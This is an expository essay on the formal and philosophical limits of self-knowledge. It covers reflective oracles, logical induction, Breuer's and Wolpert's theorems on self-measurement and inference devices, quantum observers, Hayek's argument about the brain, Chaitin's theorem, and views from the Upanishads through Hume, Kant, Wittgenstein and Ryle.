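In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that immediately answers a certain kind of question, even if no program could work out the answers. An oracle for the halting problem could determine which ordinary programs stop. But it couldn't do this for programs that use the oracle, because such a program could do the opposite of the oracle's answer.

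*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use it. The programs can toss coins, and each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

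Now let M query the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* were below 0.5, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and *q* would be 1. If *q* were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer no and *q* would be 0. So *q* is exactly 0.5, and there is no contradiction.

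M can therefore find out that it will output 1 about half the time, but not what it will output this time. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), a program can estimate any such probability by asking questions that each halve the range in which it might lie. Ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth, but no number of questions gives the exact value, so M can't confirm that the probability is exactly half.

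The same oracle helps when two players try to predict each other. In the game of Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs that simulate each other, neither simulation finishes. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle always reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only their own strategy. In this game, both choose heads half the time.

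No program can completely replace a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the answers of one such oracle, but it can't compute how close its guesses are. A reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem. If a program may never produce an output, Wyeth and colleagues' version of the oracle divides the probability of no output among the possible outputs, so its answers don't reveal whether the program will stop.

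Researchers have used reflective oracles to design ideal agents that predict themselves. The best-known ideal agent in AI theory is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every environment that a program could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an agent whose hypotheses are about whole universes that contain it. The agent predicts its own actions and observations, and it learns about itself from what it does.

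For this to work, the true universe has to be among the agent's hypotheses, which is difficult because that universe includes the agent and all its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct agents that meet this condition, and their predictions then converge on the true probabilities. Such an agent can also use what it learns about itself to predict similar agents. When it plays against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice. But the agent depends on the oracle, so real programs can only approximate it.

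### A program that learns its own probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an ordinary program that needs no oracle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them every day. The program treats each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy and limited potential losses can make unlimited profits.

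Suppose each day's list includes a new sentence, "Today's probability of this sentence is below 0.3." If the program kept pricing these sentences at 0.2, they would all be true, and a trader could keep buying contracts for 20 cents that pay a dollar. If it kept pricing them at 0.4, they would all be false, and a trader could profit by selling the contracts. The price therefore approaches 0.3. Traders can't exploit the tiny differences that remain, because their orders have to change gradually with the price.

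More generally, the logical inductor learns what its current probabilities are, with a margin of error that shrinks over time. It also learns to predict which programs stop, within limits. If an efficient method generates an endless series of programs that all stop, the inductor comes to give each new one a high probability of stopping, even if running it would take far too long. If the programs never stop but nobody can prove this, the inductor doesn't become certain that they run forever, but it learns to give a low probability to their stopping within any length of time that a program can calculate.

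Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their logical inductor is impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that might be. Its probabilities become coherent only in the limit, so on any given day it can be badly wrong about a particular program. For example, we can write a program that calculates the inductor's day-1,000 probability that this same program will print yes, then prints no if that probability is at least 0.5 and yes otherwise. The day-1,000 probability will be either exactly 0.5 or on the wrong side of it, and the inductor may not be able to correct it until the program has finished.

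## Measuring and recording one's own state

A system that can't predict its own future might still be able to record its current state. Suppose a computer has three bits of memory, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the first two make up an observer meant to record the state of all three. The computer has eight possible states, from 000 to 111, but the observer's two bits can hold only four different records. As with Tally, that is too few to give each state its own record.

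This kind of counting works only for finite systems. If the observer's memory were an endless row of bits, the observer could move each bit one place along and put a copy of *c* in the gap at the front. The row would then record the values that *c* and all the other bits had before the move. We should expect this from Dedekind's definition of infinity, by which an infinite collection can be matched one-to-one with a proper part of itself.

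### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds whether the system is finite or infinite, classical or quantum, and whether its laws are deterministic or involve chance.

The argument uses two maps, which are rules that pair one thing with another. The first takes each state of the whole system to the observer's state at that moment, called its restriction to the observer. For our two-bit observer, the restriction of 101 is 10. The second gives the observer's records their meaning by taking each record to what the observer can infer from it about the whole system. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) calls this the inference map.

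1. The observer is only a part of the system, so at least two different states of the whole have the same restriction. Call these states *s* and *s*′, and the observer state they share *o*.
2. The observer's record is the state that the observer is in after the measurement, so an inferred state has to agree with the record that carries it. If the observer infers *s* from the record *r*, the restriction of *s* must be *r*.
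3. To identify *s*, the observer needs a record from which it can infer *s* alone. By step 2, that record is *o*.
4. To identify *s*′, the observer needs a record from which it can infer *s*′ alone. That record is also *o*.
5. One record can't mean both "*s* alone" and "*s*′ alone", so the observer can't tell the two states apart.

In the three-bit computer, 000 and 001 are such a pair, because the observer's bits are 00 in both. Letting the record 11 stand for 001 wouldn't separate them, because the observer's bits are 00 whenever the computer is in state 001, so the record would never exist while it was true. A record of a past state doesn't have to exist during that state, so the endless row of bits can describe an earlier state in which its contents were different.

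The theorem doesn't prevent the observer from recording its own two bits. A record of 10 is compatible only with the states 100 and 101, and *a* is 1 and *b* is 0 in both. In the map regress, the difficulty seemed to come from the part of the system that holds the model. Here the record can't be wrong about that part, because it is that part, but it leaves out the rest of the system.

In a system that models itself, the part that holds the record is usually much smaller than the whole system. A person's memory, for example, is only part of the person. Breuer's theorem therefore applies to a complete record of the person's state if we treat the memory as the observer and the person as the whole system.

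### When a part determines the whole

Step 1 assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) includes this condition in its theorem, which states that at least one such pair of states exists whenever the rest of the system is nontrivial. But the assumption fails in systems where the observer's state determines everything else.

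Suppose the observer measures *c* by copying it into *b*. Right after the copying, *b* and *c* are equal, so the computer must be in state 000, 011, 100 or 111. The restrictions of these states to the observer's two bits are 00, 01, 10 and 11, which are all different. Those two bits now determine all three, so the observer has a complete record of the computer's present state, including the record itself.

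The copying erased the old value of *b*, so the observer knows less about the past than it could have. An observer with an endless row of bits could avoid this loss by first shifting its bits along the row. Both observers must rely on the copying to work. If a fault leaves the two-bit observer's computer in state 001, the observer's bits are 00 and it infers 000, just as it would if nothing had gone wrong. It could check by copying *c* into *a* as well, but then it would rely on the second copy.

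What the theorem rules out therefore depends on which states we count as possible. If we count every combination of values, the theorem rules out a complete record of the present for any observer that is only part of a system. If we count only the states that can occur after a reliable measurement, a complete record may exist. This exception is unlikely to apply to people, because we know of no process that ties the position of every atom in someone's body to the contents of their memory.

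### Observing one's own answer

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a diagonal argument to show that an observer can't answer every question about itself, even one at a time. Counting the observer's states leaves this open. The argument concerns properties that a system definitely has or lacks, and it requires that an observer who can test for such a property can also test for its opposite by swapping "yes" and "no".

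The outcome on an observer's display is a property of this kind. If the observer could test whether its display shows "yes", it could also test whether its display shows "no". In the second test, a correct display would show "yes" exactly when it showed "no", which is impossible.

An observer could easily pass the first test by always showing "yes". Aerts requires the opposite test as well because we haven't observed that something is the case if we would have got the same outcome when it wasn't. A display stuck on "yes" is right about itself, but it hasn't observed its own state.

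### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, developed a similar idea into a general theory of observation, prediction and memory. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering the whole of time. An *inference device* is a pair of functions (X, Y) on U. X(u) is the device's setup in history *u*, including the question someone has asked it. Y(u) is its answer, yes or no. The device can include the scientist who uses an instrument as well as the instrument itself.

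Let Γ be anything that varies between histories, such as the sky over Greenwich at noon tomorrow. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, some setup *x* guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" This means that in every history u with X(u) = *x*, the device answers yes if Γ(u) = γ and no otherwise.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories. With the sky as Γ, it looks like this:

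| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | yes | cloudy |
| 2 | B | no | cloudy |
| 3 | A | no | clear |

Setup A always gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" Setup B occurs only in history 2, where "no" is the right answer to "Will it be clear?" The device therefore infers the sky. Wolpert points out that this definition is very lenient, because a device passes even if it gets the right answer by accident. That makes the impossibility results stronger, since a device that fails this test would also fail a stricter one.

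No device can infer everything. The proof takes Γ to be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Y equal to no?" In any history with that setup, Y would be yes if and only if Y were no, which is impossible.

Wolpert also turns this into a question about the outside world. Suppose that Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect able to calculate the entire future, has to answer a question at eleven o'clock. We collect every state the universe could be in at eleven with Laplace answering yes, and use the laws of physics to work out the set of states they lead to at noon. Then we ask Laplace, "Will the universe be outside this set at noon?" If he answers yes, he is wrong, because the universe will be inside the set. If he answers no, he is also wrong, because the universe will be outside it, provided that the laws never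 lead two different states to the same later state.

The definition of inference doesn't depend on the order of events, so the same proof applies to observation and memory. To construct a question about yesterday, we take the states in which Laplace answers yes and trace them backwards in time instead of forwards. Wolpert concludes that no general-purpose device for observing or recording can be infallible, even if it answers long after the event or someone has stored the correct answer in its program.

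The proof doesn't assume any particular laws of physics, which affect only which histories belong to U. It works for a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and for one with faster-than-light signals and computers that can solve the halting problem. The halting theorem, by comparison, is about what programs can calculate.

However, the theorem doesn't show that anything in particular is unknowable. Wolpert proves that for any single Γ, some device can infer it. The proof guarantees only that a device will fail on a question about its own answer, though the device may also get ordinary questions wrong, such as whether it will be cloudy at noon. Anyone can read the display of a device that answers "no" to everything, but the device can't correctly confirm that its answer is no. The limit matters in practice when something people care about depends on the answer, as with the box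 that flashes the opposite of the predicted light.

### Two devices that study each other

Wolpert's second theorem is that two *distinguishable* devices can't both infer each other's answers. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so that choosing a question for one doesn't limit the choice of question for the other.

We can picture the proof with a grid like one that Wolpert uses. Each row is a setup for Bob, each column is a setup for Alice, and each square contains the answers they give with those setups. To infer Alice's answer, Bob needs two rows:

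- a row in which Bob's answer always matches Alice's, for the question "Is Alice's answer yes?"
- a row in which it always differs from Alice's, for the question "Is Alice's answer no?"

Alice likewise needs one column where the answers match and one where they differ. But Bob's matching row crosses Alice's differing column in one square, where the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

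The theorem assumes that the devices are distinguishable, because otherwise that square might be empty. If Alice and Bob never receive those two questions together, each may be able to infer the other. When the questions are independent, at most one device in a group can infer all the rest. Two scientists therefore couldn't both be infallible about each other's conclusions, though one of them might be infallible about the other's.

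### Quantum observers

Quantum theory adds a kind of fact that an observer inside a system can't detect. An electron's spin can be in a superposition of up and down. Experiments can detect interference between the two states, so the electron isn't simply in one of them without anyone knowing which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2002) describes a small lamp that lights if an electron's spin is up and stays dark if it is down. If the electron starts in a superposition, quantum theory predicts that the lamp and the electron end up in a superposition of "up and lit" and "down and dark". An outside apparatus could in principle detect this superposition by measuring both the lamp and the electron.

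Breuer's theorem implies that the lamp can't distinguish the superposition from an ordinary mixture, in which the pair is either "up and lit" or "down and dark", because both states have the same restriction to the lamp. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, adds that an apparatus may systematically mistake the superposition for the mixture.

*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* disputes this, arguing that the theorem's main condition fails for some models of measurement, so an observer could tell the two cases apart from inside. But according to the paper, the observer still can't directly measure the quantity that distinguishes them, because it is incompatible with the one the observer is already measuring.

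The physicist Carlo Rovelli builds this limit into an interpretation of quantum theory, in which a system has properties only in relation to other systems. The lamp's information about the electron is a correlation between the two. In *Relational Quantum Mechanics and the Determinacy Problem*, Brown (2009) quotes Rovelli as saying that "there is no meaning in being correlated with oneself". Brown compares this to thermodynamics, where the second law seems to fail when energy enters a system from outside and our description leaves out the source. The lamp's description of the measurement is similarly incomplete because it leaves out the lamp.

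Self-inspection also disturbs the system. In classical physics, we can imagine making the disturbance as small as we like. Svozil points out that quantum systems exchange energy in discrete amounts, which fundamentally limits how they can inspect themselves.

In the 1980s the philosopher David Albert described a quantum automaton that seems to know more about itself than any outsider could. The automaton measures an electron's spin and stores the result in a register, which puts the electron and the register in a superposition. In that state, a joint quantity of the two, called J, has a definite value. J is incompatible with the spin, meaning that measuring the spin disturbs J. An outsider who learns the spin can therefore no longer predict J.

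The automaton can also measure J and store the result in a second register. This doesn't disturb the superposition, because J already has a definite value. The automaton then has a record of both the spin and J, and can correctly predict a measurement of either. It can't give an outsider the same ability, because telling them the spin would disturb J. This looks like a physical case of privileged access.

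Monton replies in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) that an automaton of this kind can predict and measure both values but can't know both at once. If someone measures J first and the spin afterwards, both predictions come true. But on the usual rule, a quantity has a value only if a measurement is certain to give that value, and no quantum state makes both results certain. So J and the spin never both have values at the same time for the automaton to know. Some interpretations of quantum theory use a different rule, so how much the automaton knows depends partly on which interpretation is right.

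### Whether a second observer removes the limit

Albert's automaton can measure J because its second register is outside the system being measured, which consists of the electron and the first register. The second register is in effect a second observer. Breuer's theorem still applies to the larger system that includes the second register, and only a further apparatus could measure that register's correlations with the rest.

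The same thing happens with ordinary bits. A second computer with three bits can hold a different record for each of the first computer's eight states. But the two computers together have 64 states, and the second can hold only eight records. A third computer with six bits could record the state of both, but not its own state as well, if all the bits can vary independently.

This regress is harmless for many purposes. A doctor examining a patient doesn't need to record the doctor's own state, so one outside observer is enough. But the doctor's record isn't yet the patient's self-model. If the second computer sent its three-bit record back to the first, the two-bit observer wouldn't have room for it, and storing any part of it could change the state it described.

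Wolpert argues that Laplace couldn't avoid the first theorem by building more devices, each able to infer something the others can't, and an overseer to choose among them. The whole team, including Laplace and the overseer, would still receive a question and give an answer, so it would be another inference device, and there would be something it couldn't infer.

Fields and colleagues argue that when one component of a system monitors the others, it can't determine by measurement everything another component can detect or how that component responds to every input. Adding more monitors doesn't make the system's model of itself complete.

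Part of their proof is that a measuring apparatus reads fewer bits than it has working parts, so it can't count those parts. This is less decisive than it sounds, because a number up to a thousand takes only ten bits to store, and a system can count its parts one at a time if it has access to them. They appeal more convincingly to Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of tests can establish what a sealed box does, since another box might give the same results on every test and then behave differently.

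A monitor could avoid this problem if an engineer gave it the other component's program. Fields and colleagues reply that, by Rice's theorem, having the program doesn't in general let a system work out what the program does. But like the halting theorem, Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to finite systems such as the ones they discuss. If the program and its memory are small enough, the monitor can try every input from every state.

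## Whether a mind is too complex to understand itself

Nobody could test a human brain by trying every input in every state, because there are too many of both. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that more time wouldn't help. He thought a brain can learn the general principle on which it works but can never explain its own workings in detail.

### Explaining the principle and explaining the detail

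Most people can explain roughly how a clock makes its hands turn at a steady speed. Hayek calls this an explanation of the principle. Predicting where the hands of a particular clock will be at a particular moment takes an explanation of the detail, which we can get by adding measurements to the model. We also know how waves form and travel, but we will probably never be able to explain a wave on the open sea in detail, because too many things affect it.

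Hayek thought that the obstacle in the brain's case was absolute, not just practical. He saw the mind as an apparatus of classification. The nervous system sorts incoming signals by responding to them differently, and explaining something is a more elaborate kind of sorting, in which the brain builds a model of many elements at once. His argument then runs as follows:

1. To explain a thing in detail, a brain must classify it in every respect that matters.
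2. An apparatus of classification must be more complex than anything it classifies.
3. Nothing is more complex than itself.
4. So no brain can explain itself in detail.

Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, gives a weaker version of premise 2, that an apparatus can't explain anything more complex than itself. This version wouldn't rule out a brain explaining itself, because a brain is exactly as complex as itself. The argument therefore depends on Hayek's stronger wording.

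Hayek argues that explaining the mind one process at a time wouldn't help either, because each mental process is defined only by its relations to all the others. He also uses a version of the map regress, in which a full account of how we picture the world would have to include a picture of that picture, and so on. As with Royce's map, this argument works only if every part needs its own separate picture.

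A popular saying makes much the same point as Hayek: if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated the remark to around 1938. The only evidence O'Toole found for that date is the son's footnote. Other writers have credited the biologist Lyall Watson, and Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* names Emerson W. Pugh, an IBM engineer born in 1929, who would have been a child at the time. The saying assumes that a brain's ability to understand can never catch up with the difficulty of understanding it, which Hayek tried to prove.

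### What Hayek's measure compares

Hayek measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which an apparatus classifies it. Suppose a machine sorts fruit by whether it is ripe, whether it is large and whether it is bruised. Each fruit is classified under three headings, so its complexity is 3. The machine has to respond differently to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of fruit, so the machine's complexity is 8. With twenty features, the fruit's complexity would be 20 and the machine's would be 1,048,576.

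The machine's number is always higher because it counts the responses the machine could give, while the object's number counts the properties the object has. Hayek's own example is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, while the machine must be able to respond to many. But the machine also has only one length, and a second machine of the same design could measure it. So by this count, an apparatus can classify something of its own kind.

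Hayek could reply that a detailed explanation of a sorting machine has to cover all its responses, not just its length. He says that a scheme for classifying other classification schemes would have to be far more complex than they are. If a fruit sorter keeps or discards each of the eight kinds, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sorters, and a device that responded differently to each would need 256 responses. But describing one particular sorter takes only eight answers, one for each kind of fruit, or fewer if they follow a rule such as "keep whatever is ripe and not bruised". Finding those answers takes only eight trials. A device needs the extra complexity to respond differently to every possible sorter, but a mind trying to explain itself has to explain only one mind.

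Another of Hayek's examples is a calculating machine that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. It can't show how many different calculations it can perform, because the additions of two different numbers alone come to 250,000,000,000,000,000. But it could show that number in two halves, first 250,000,000 and then 000,000,000, and the user would then have the whole answer even though the display never held it all at once.

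### Storing, describing, explaining and predicting

One measure of complexity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because one short line of code prints it. But fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Changing the programming language changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

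The computer scientist Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses a sequence that separates several meanings of "understanding". The sequence is a million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, followed by zeros forever. Nobody can store the whole sequence, because it never ends. Describing it with a program takes about a million bits, because the program has to contain the tosses. Once the tosses are over, predicting it takes a single instruction, "answer 0". And we can explain it, in Hayek's sense of giving the principle, by saying that someone tossed a coin a million times and then stopped.

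A system can also be easy to describe but hard to predict. A short program can go through every possible proof in arithmetic, shortest first, and print each theorem it reaches. Its text describes its behaviour completely, but no method can determine, for every statement, whether the program will ever print it. The difficulty doesn't come from the program being more complex than we are.

The Nautilus article *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis* describes efforts to map every connection between the neurons of a brain, and raises a different concern, that understanding hasn't kept pace with the size of the datasets. A computer could store such a map even if no one could explain what the brain does.

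Legg's main result comes close to a correct version of Hayek's premise. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can write a slightly longer program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a description of up to *n* bits must be about *n* bits long, even with unlimited time and data. But a program that predicts only one sequence never has to be much longer than that sequence's shortest description, and it may be far shorter. Like the example of the 256 sorters, Legg's theorem limits an all-purpose explainer, but not a system that needs a correct account of one thing.

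A system with regularities can contain a description of itself that is much shorter than a list of its parts. Suppose a computer is made of a thousand identical chips wired in a row. A plan of one chip, with a note to repeat it a thousand times, describes the whole computer's construction, and might fit in one chip's memory. Quines use a similar regularity, since much of a quine's text repeats the rest.

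Brains must have regularities too. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data, far too little to list each of the brain's hundred trillion or so connections, so growth must follow more general rules. Chance and experience add detail that those rules don't contain. A short account could therefore state the principle by which brains develop but leave out most of what makes one person's brain different from another's. This is close to Hayek's conclusion, but it depends on facts about brains, not on a law about all classifying systems. Breuer's theorem would be a further obstacle to a record that had to distinguish every state a brain could be in.

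### Chaitin's theorem

A theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin limits what anyone can prove about whether a system's short description of itself could be made shorter. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) states it for any sound formal system that contains some basic arithmetic. For each such system there is a number *c* such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it) greater than *c*.

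To prove this, we write a program that searches the system's proofs for one showing that a particular string has a complexity above *c*, and then prints that string. Suppose the search instructions take up 10,000 bits. If *c* is 20,000, writing it down takes another 15 bits, so the whole program is 10,015 bits long. If the search succeeded, the proof would be true, because the system is sound, and this program would print a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. That is impossible, so the search never succeeds. Chaitin compared the theorem to Berry's paradox, in which "the smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words" seems to name that number in far fewer.

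Only finitely many strings have a complexity of *c* or less. According to the mathematics wiki nLab, a system may be able to prove that all the others are more complex than *c*, but it can't prove this for any particular one. It can therefore prove for only finitely many strings that they have no description shorter than themselves.

Suppose that a program's text is 50,000 bits long and someone finds a 30,000-bit program that prints it. We can prove that this description is correct by running it. To prove that it is the shortest, we would have to show that the text's complexity is greater than 29,999, which Chaitin's theorem rules out in our system if *c* is 20,000. The description may still be the shortest, and it is complete either way. An outsider who relies on the same axioms can't prove that it is the shortest either, so the limit isn't specific to self-knowledge.

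Raatikainen refutes Chaitin's larger conclusion, that a formal system can't prove a string to be more complex than the system itself. That conclusion would have looked like a mathematical version of Hayek's premise. We can make a system's axioms as complicated as we like by defining new terms, without enabling it to prove anything new in the old terms, and the limit on how complex it can prove a string to be stays the same. That limit depends on the first program, in whatever order we have numbered the programs, that never stops but that the system can't prove never stops. With a suitable numbering, a very weak theory of arithmetic and standard set theory have exactly the same limit. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, finds that a newer strategy for defending Chaitin's conclusion also fails.

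### Understanding over time and between people

Hayek limited his claim to what we can explain "by means of the same brain", and he allowed an exception. People who knew the principle on which brains work might build a machine that reproduced a brain's action and predicted what it would do. He saw no contradiction in this, since people already build calculating machines to solve problems that nobody has solved before.

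This exception is broad, because notebooks, computers and colleagues also let people work out what one brain can't work out alone. *The End of Inquiry?*, a paper about the limits of science, argues that those limits should not be judged by a single unassisted brain, because people use technology to extend their minds and to pool what they know. No engineer can think about every part of an airliner at once, but they can look up any part, and other engineers can check the result.

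If understanding requires a grasp of the whole, and looking things up doesn't count, then nobody understands an airliner, and failing to understand the brain would not be unusual. Hayek's argument applies again if the team has to explain all of itself, including its notebooks and computers, but people who want to know how their own brains work aren't asking for that explanation.

Hayek also argued that to explain our own knowledge, we would have to act on it and at the same time have further knowledge of what determines it. We can avoid this by making a decision today and studying it tomorrow. Tomorrow's study will rest on other assumptions, which we can examine the day after. In a later passage, quoted in Feser's *Hayek's Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, Hayek claimed more cautiously that a mind could come to state any particular rule of its thought, but that whenever it becomes able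 to state one, it relies on a higher rule that it can't yet state.

This claim is not true of every system that follows rules. When Tally prints its forty instructions, the one that does the copying is among them, so Tally prints the rule it is following without needing a higher one. Feser supports Hayek by pointing out that any written rule needs interpreting, so at some point we must simply act. That is true of Tally too, whose hardware carries out instructions without looking up how to interpret them. But a rule can be written down even if a system that follows it doesn't look it up. Human thought may still depend on habits that people can't fully put into words, which is a question for psychology.

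### Hayek and McGinn

The philosopher Colin McGinn has defended a limit that is easy to confuse with Hayek's. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains how the brain produces consciousness, and that human minds are closed to that property.

Hayek thinks the limit is quantitative, so a more complex brain built on the same principles as ours might explain ours in detail. He thinks we already know the general principle, whereas McGinn thinks we lack it and that more of the same kind of thinking wouldn't supply it. Both accept that the mind is part of nature. *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* (2013) explains that, for Hayek, we should expect difficulty explaining the mind if it is a causal system, so this difficulty can't be evidence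 that it isn't one.

Marsh nevertheless groups the two together, on the grounds that Hayek thought we could never explain how experience relates to the physical world. Feser sees them as near opposites. On his reading, Hayek's theory can explain sensory qualities such as colours and sounds, but implies that we will never fully understand meaning and reasoning. *The Sensory Order* partly supports both readings, since Hayek offers a general account of how a nervous system could produce sensory qualities but says we will never be able to tell which physical events correspond to a particular experience.

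Hayek's argument has premises about complexity that we can test by counting, whereas McGinn's depends on a claim about which concepts human beings can form. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn hasn't established that claim. An answer might seem unintelligible to us even though we can represent it, just as physicists can write down and use quantum theory while still disagreeing about what it means.

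*The end of science?* (2020) goes further and puts the burden of proof on McGinn's side. It argues that since people can combine tools for thinking in endlessly many ways, anyone who calls a problem permanently closed should show that no combination would bring us closer to a solution. This is a demanding standard because nobody could examine every combination, but McGinn's claim does cover all of them. It would be fairer to ask for a reason to think that new tools only store and calculate more and never give people new concepts. Mathematical notation is evidence that some tools do give people new concepts, because it lets people reason about hundred-dimensional spaces that nobody can picture.

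## The subject that cannot observe itself

Hayek and McGinn traced the limits of self-understanding to particular facts about minds, such as how complex they are or which concepts they can form. An older claim, that the knower can't be among the things it knows, doesn't depend on such facts.

### From the Upanishads to Ryle

One of the earliest versions of this idea is in the *Brihadaranyaka Upanishad*, a Sanskrit scripture from about the seventh century BC. Ushasta asks the sage Yajnavalkya to describe the self, then complains that the sage has only pointed it out, as if saying "this is a cow". In Patrick Olivelle's translation, excerpted on Wikiquote, Yajnavalkya replies, "You can't see the seer who does the seeing." He says the same of the hearer and the thinker, but he has no doubt that the seer exists.

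The Scottish philosopher Hume, in *Of Personal Identity* (1739), reported looking inward for a self and always finding some particular perception instead, such as heat, shade or pain. He concluded that we have no idea of a self apart from our perceptions, and that he could truly be said not to exist when sound sleep removed all his perceptions. But if Yajnavalkya is right, Hume's search would have failed even if there was a self, so we can't tell from its failure which of them is right.

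Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the words "I think" can accompany any of a person's thoughts but give no information about what kind of thing does the thinking.

Schopenhauer, in *On the Fourth Class of Objects for the Subject*, quotes the Upanishad and gives a reason for it. All knowledge involves a knower and something known. When we look inward, we find our own willing, so we know ourselves as beings that want and decide but never as beings that know. Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, argued more narrowly in 1830 that psychologists couldn't build a science on introspection, because a thinker can't split in two, with one half reasoning and the other watching.

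Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had read Schopenhauer, wrote in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that the subject is a limit of the world and not a part of it. A book called "The World as I Found It" would report on its author's body and on which limbs obeyed the author's will, but it couldn't mention the subject. Wittgenstein compared this to sight, where "you do not really see the eye" and nothing in the visual field allows us to conclude that an eye is seeing it.

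In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle tried to explain what he called the systematic elusiveness of "I" without any hidden subject. When I comment on something I have done, my comment is about that act and not about itself. I can then comment on the comment, but the new comment is not about itself either. Schopenhauer thought the knower could never be known, but on Ryle's account only the latest comment is left out, and the next comment can be about it.

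### An instrument applied to itself

One argument that a subject cannot observe itself is structural. A finger can't point at itself, as Ryle notes, and a missile can't be its own target. In the same way, Schopenhauer argues that a knower would have to step outside its own knowing to know it.

But an eye can see itself in a mirror. Wittgenstein could reply that the eye in the mirror is just one more thing in the visual field, and that nothing in the image shows which eye is doing the seeing. That is true of a single glance, but someone who shuts one eye, covers the other and finds that the scene has gone dark has good evidence that those eyes were doing the seeing.

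A defender of the argument might say that this finds only an organ, while the subject is whatever is aware of the organ. But if "subject" means whatever is observing and never what is observed, the subject is unobservable by definition. It doesn't follow that the thing doing the observing has any properties we can't discover. John Case's robot reads its whole program in a mirror, including the instructions for reading. The argument from structure therefore doesn't rule out a complete description.

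Schopenhauer expected people to object that they not only know things but also know that they know them. He answered that "I know that I know" adds nothing to "I know", and challenged anyone who disagreed to have one without the other. Ryle provides an example of knowing without knowing that one knows. When a clock stops, people sometimes notice that the ticking has ended, although they had been registering the sound without being aware of it. Schopenhauer is right that nobody can know that they know something without knowing it, but people can know something without knowing that they know it, so the two are not the same.

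Ryle's rule about comments has exceptions too. It holds for mimicry, because a word can't be a parody of itself, but a description can cover itself, as the shop owner's inventory did with its line for "this sheet". "Take this with a pinch of salt" both gives advice and advises you how to take it, which Ryle claims a speaker can't do at the same time.

### Reflection that comes too late

Another argument concerns the limits of attention. To observe my own listening while I listen to a flute, I would have to attend to two things at once. Perhaps I can, but Ryle points out that there must be some limit to how many things a person can attend to at once. If the limit is two, I can't also attend to my observation of the listening. Ryle also repeats Hume's point that nobody can calmly study their own panic, because anyone who is calm is not panicking.

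John Stuart Mill had already replied to Comte in 1865 that we can study a thought through memory, just after it occurs. Ryle agrees that we learn through memory much of what philosophers say we learn through introspection. We know as much about panic and amusement as about our other states of mind, even though we can examine them only afterwards. But memories fade, and someone who vividly remembers yesterday's twinge may still not know whether it was compassion or guilt.

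Comte also assumed that the thinker has no separate parts that could observe each other. Two night guards can each check that the other is awake, so both are watched and neither has to watch himself. Parts of a brain could monitor one another in a similar way. Wolpert's theorem about two devices implies that the guards can't both be infallible about each other if their questions are independent, but their checks can be useful even if they are sometimes wrong.

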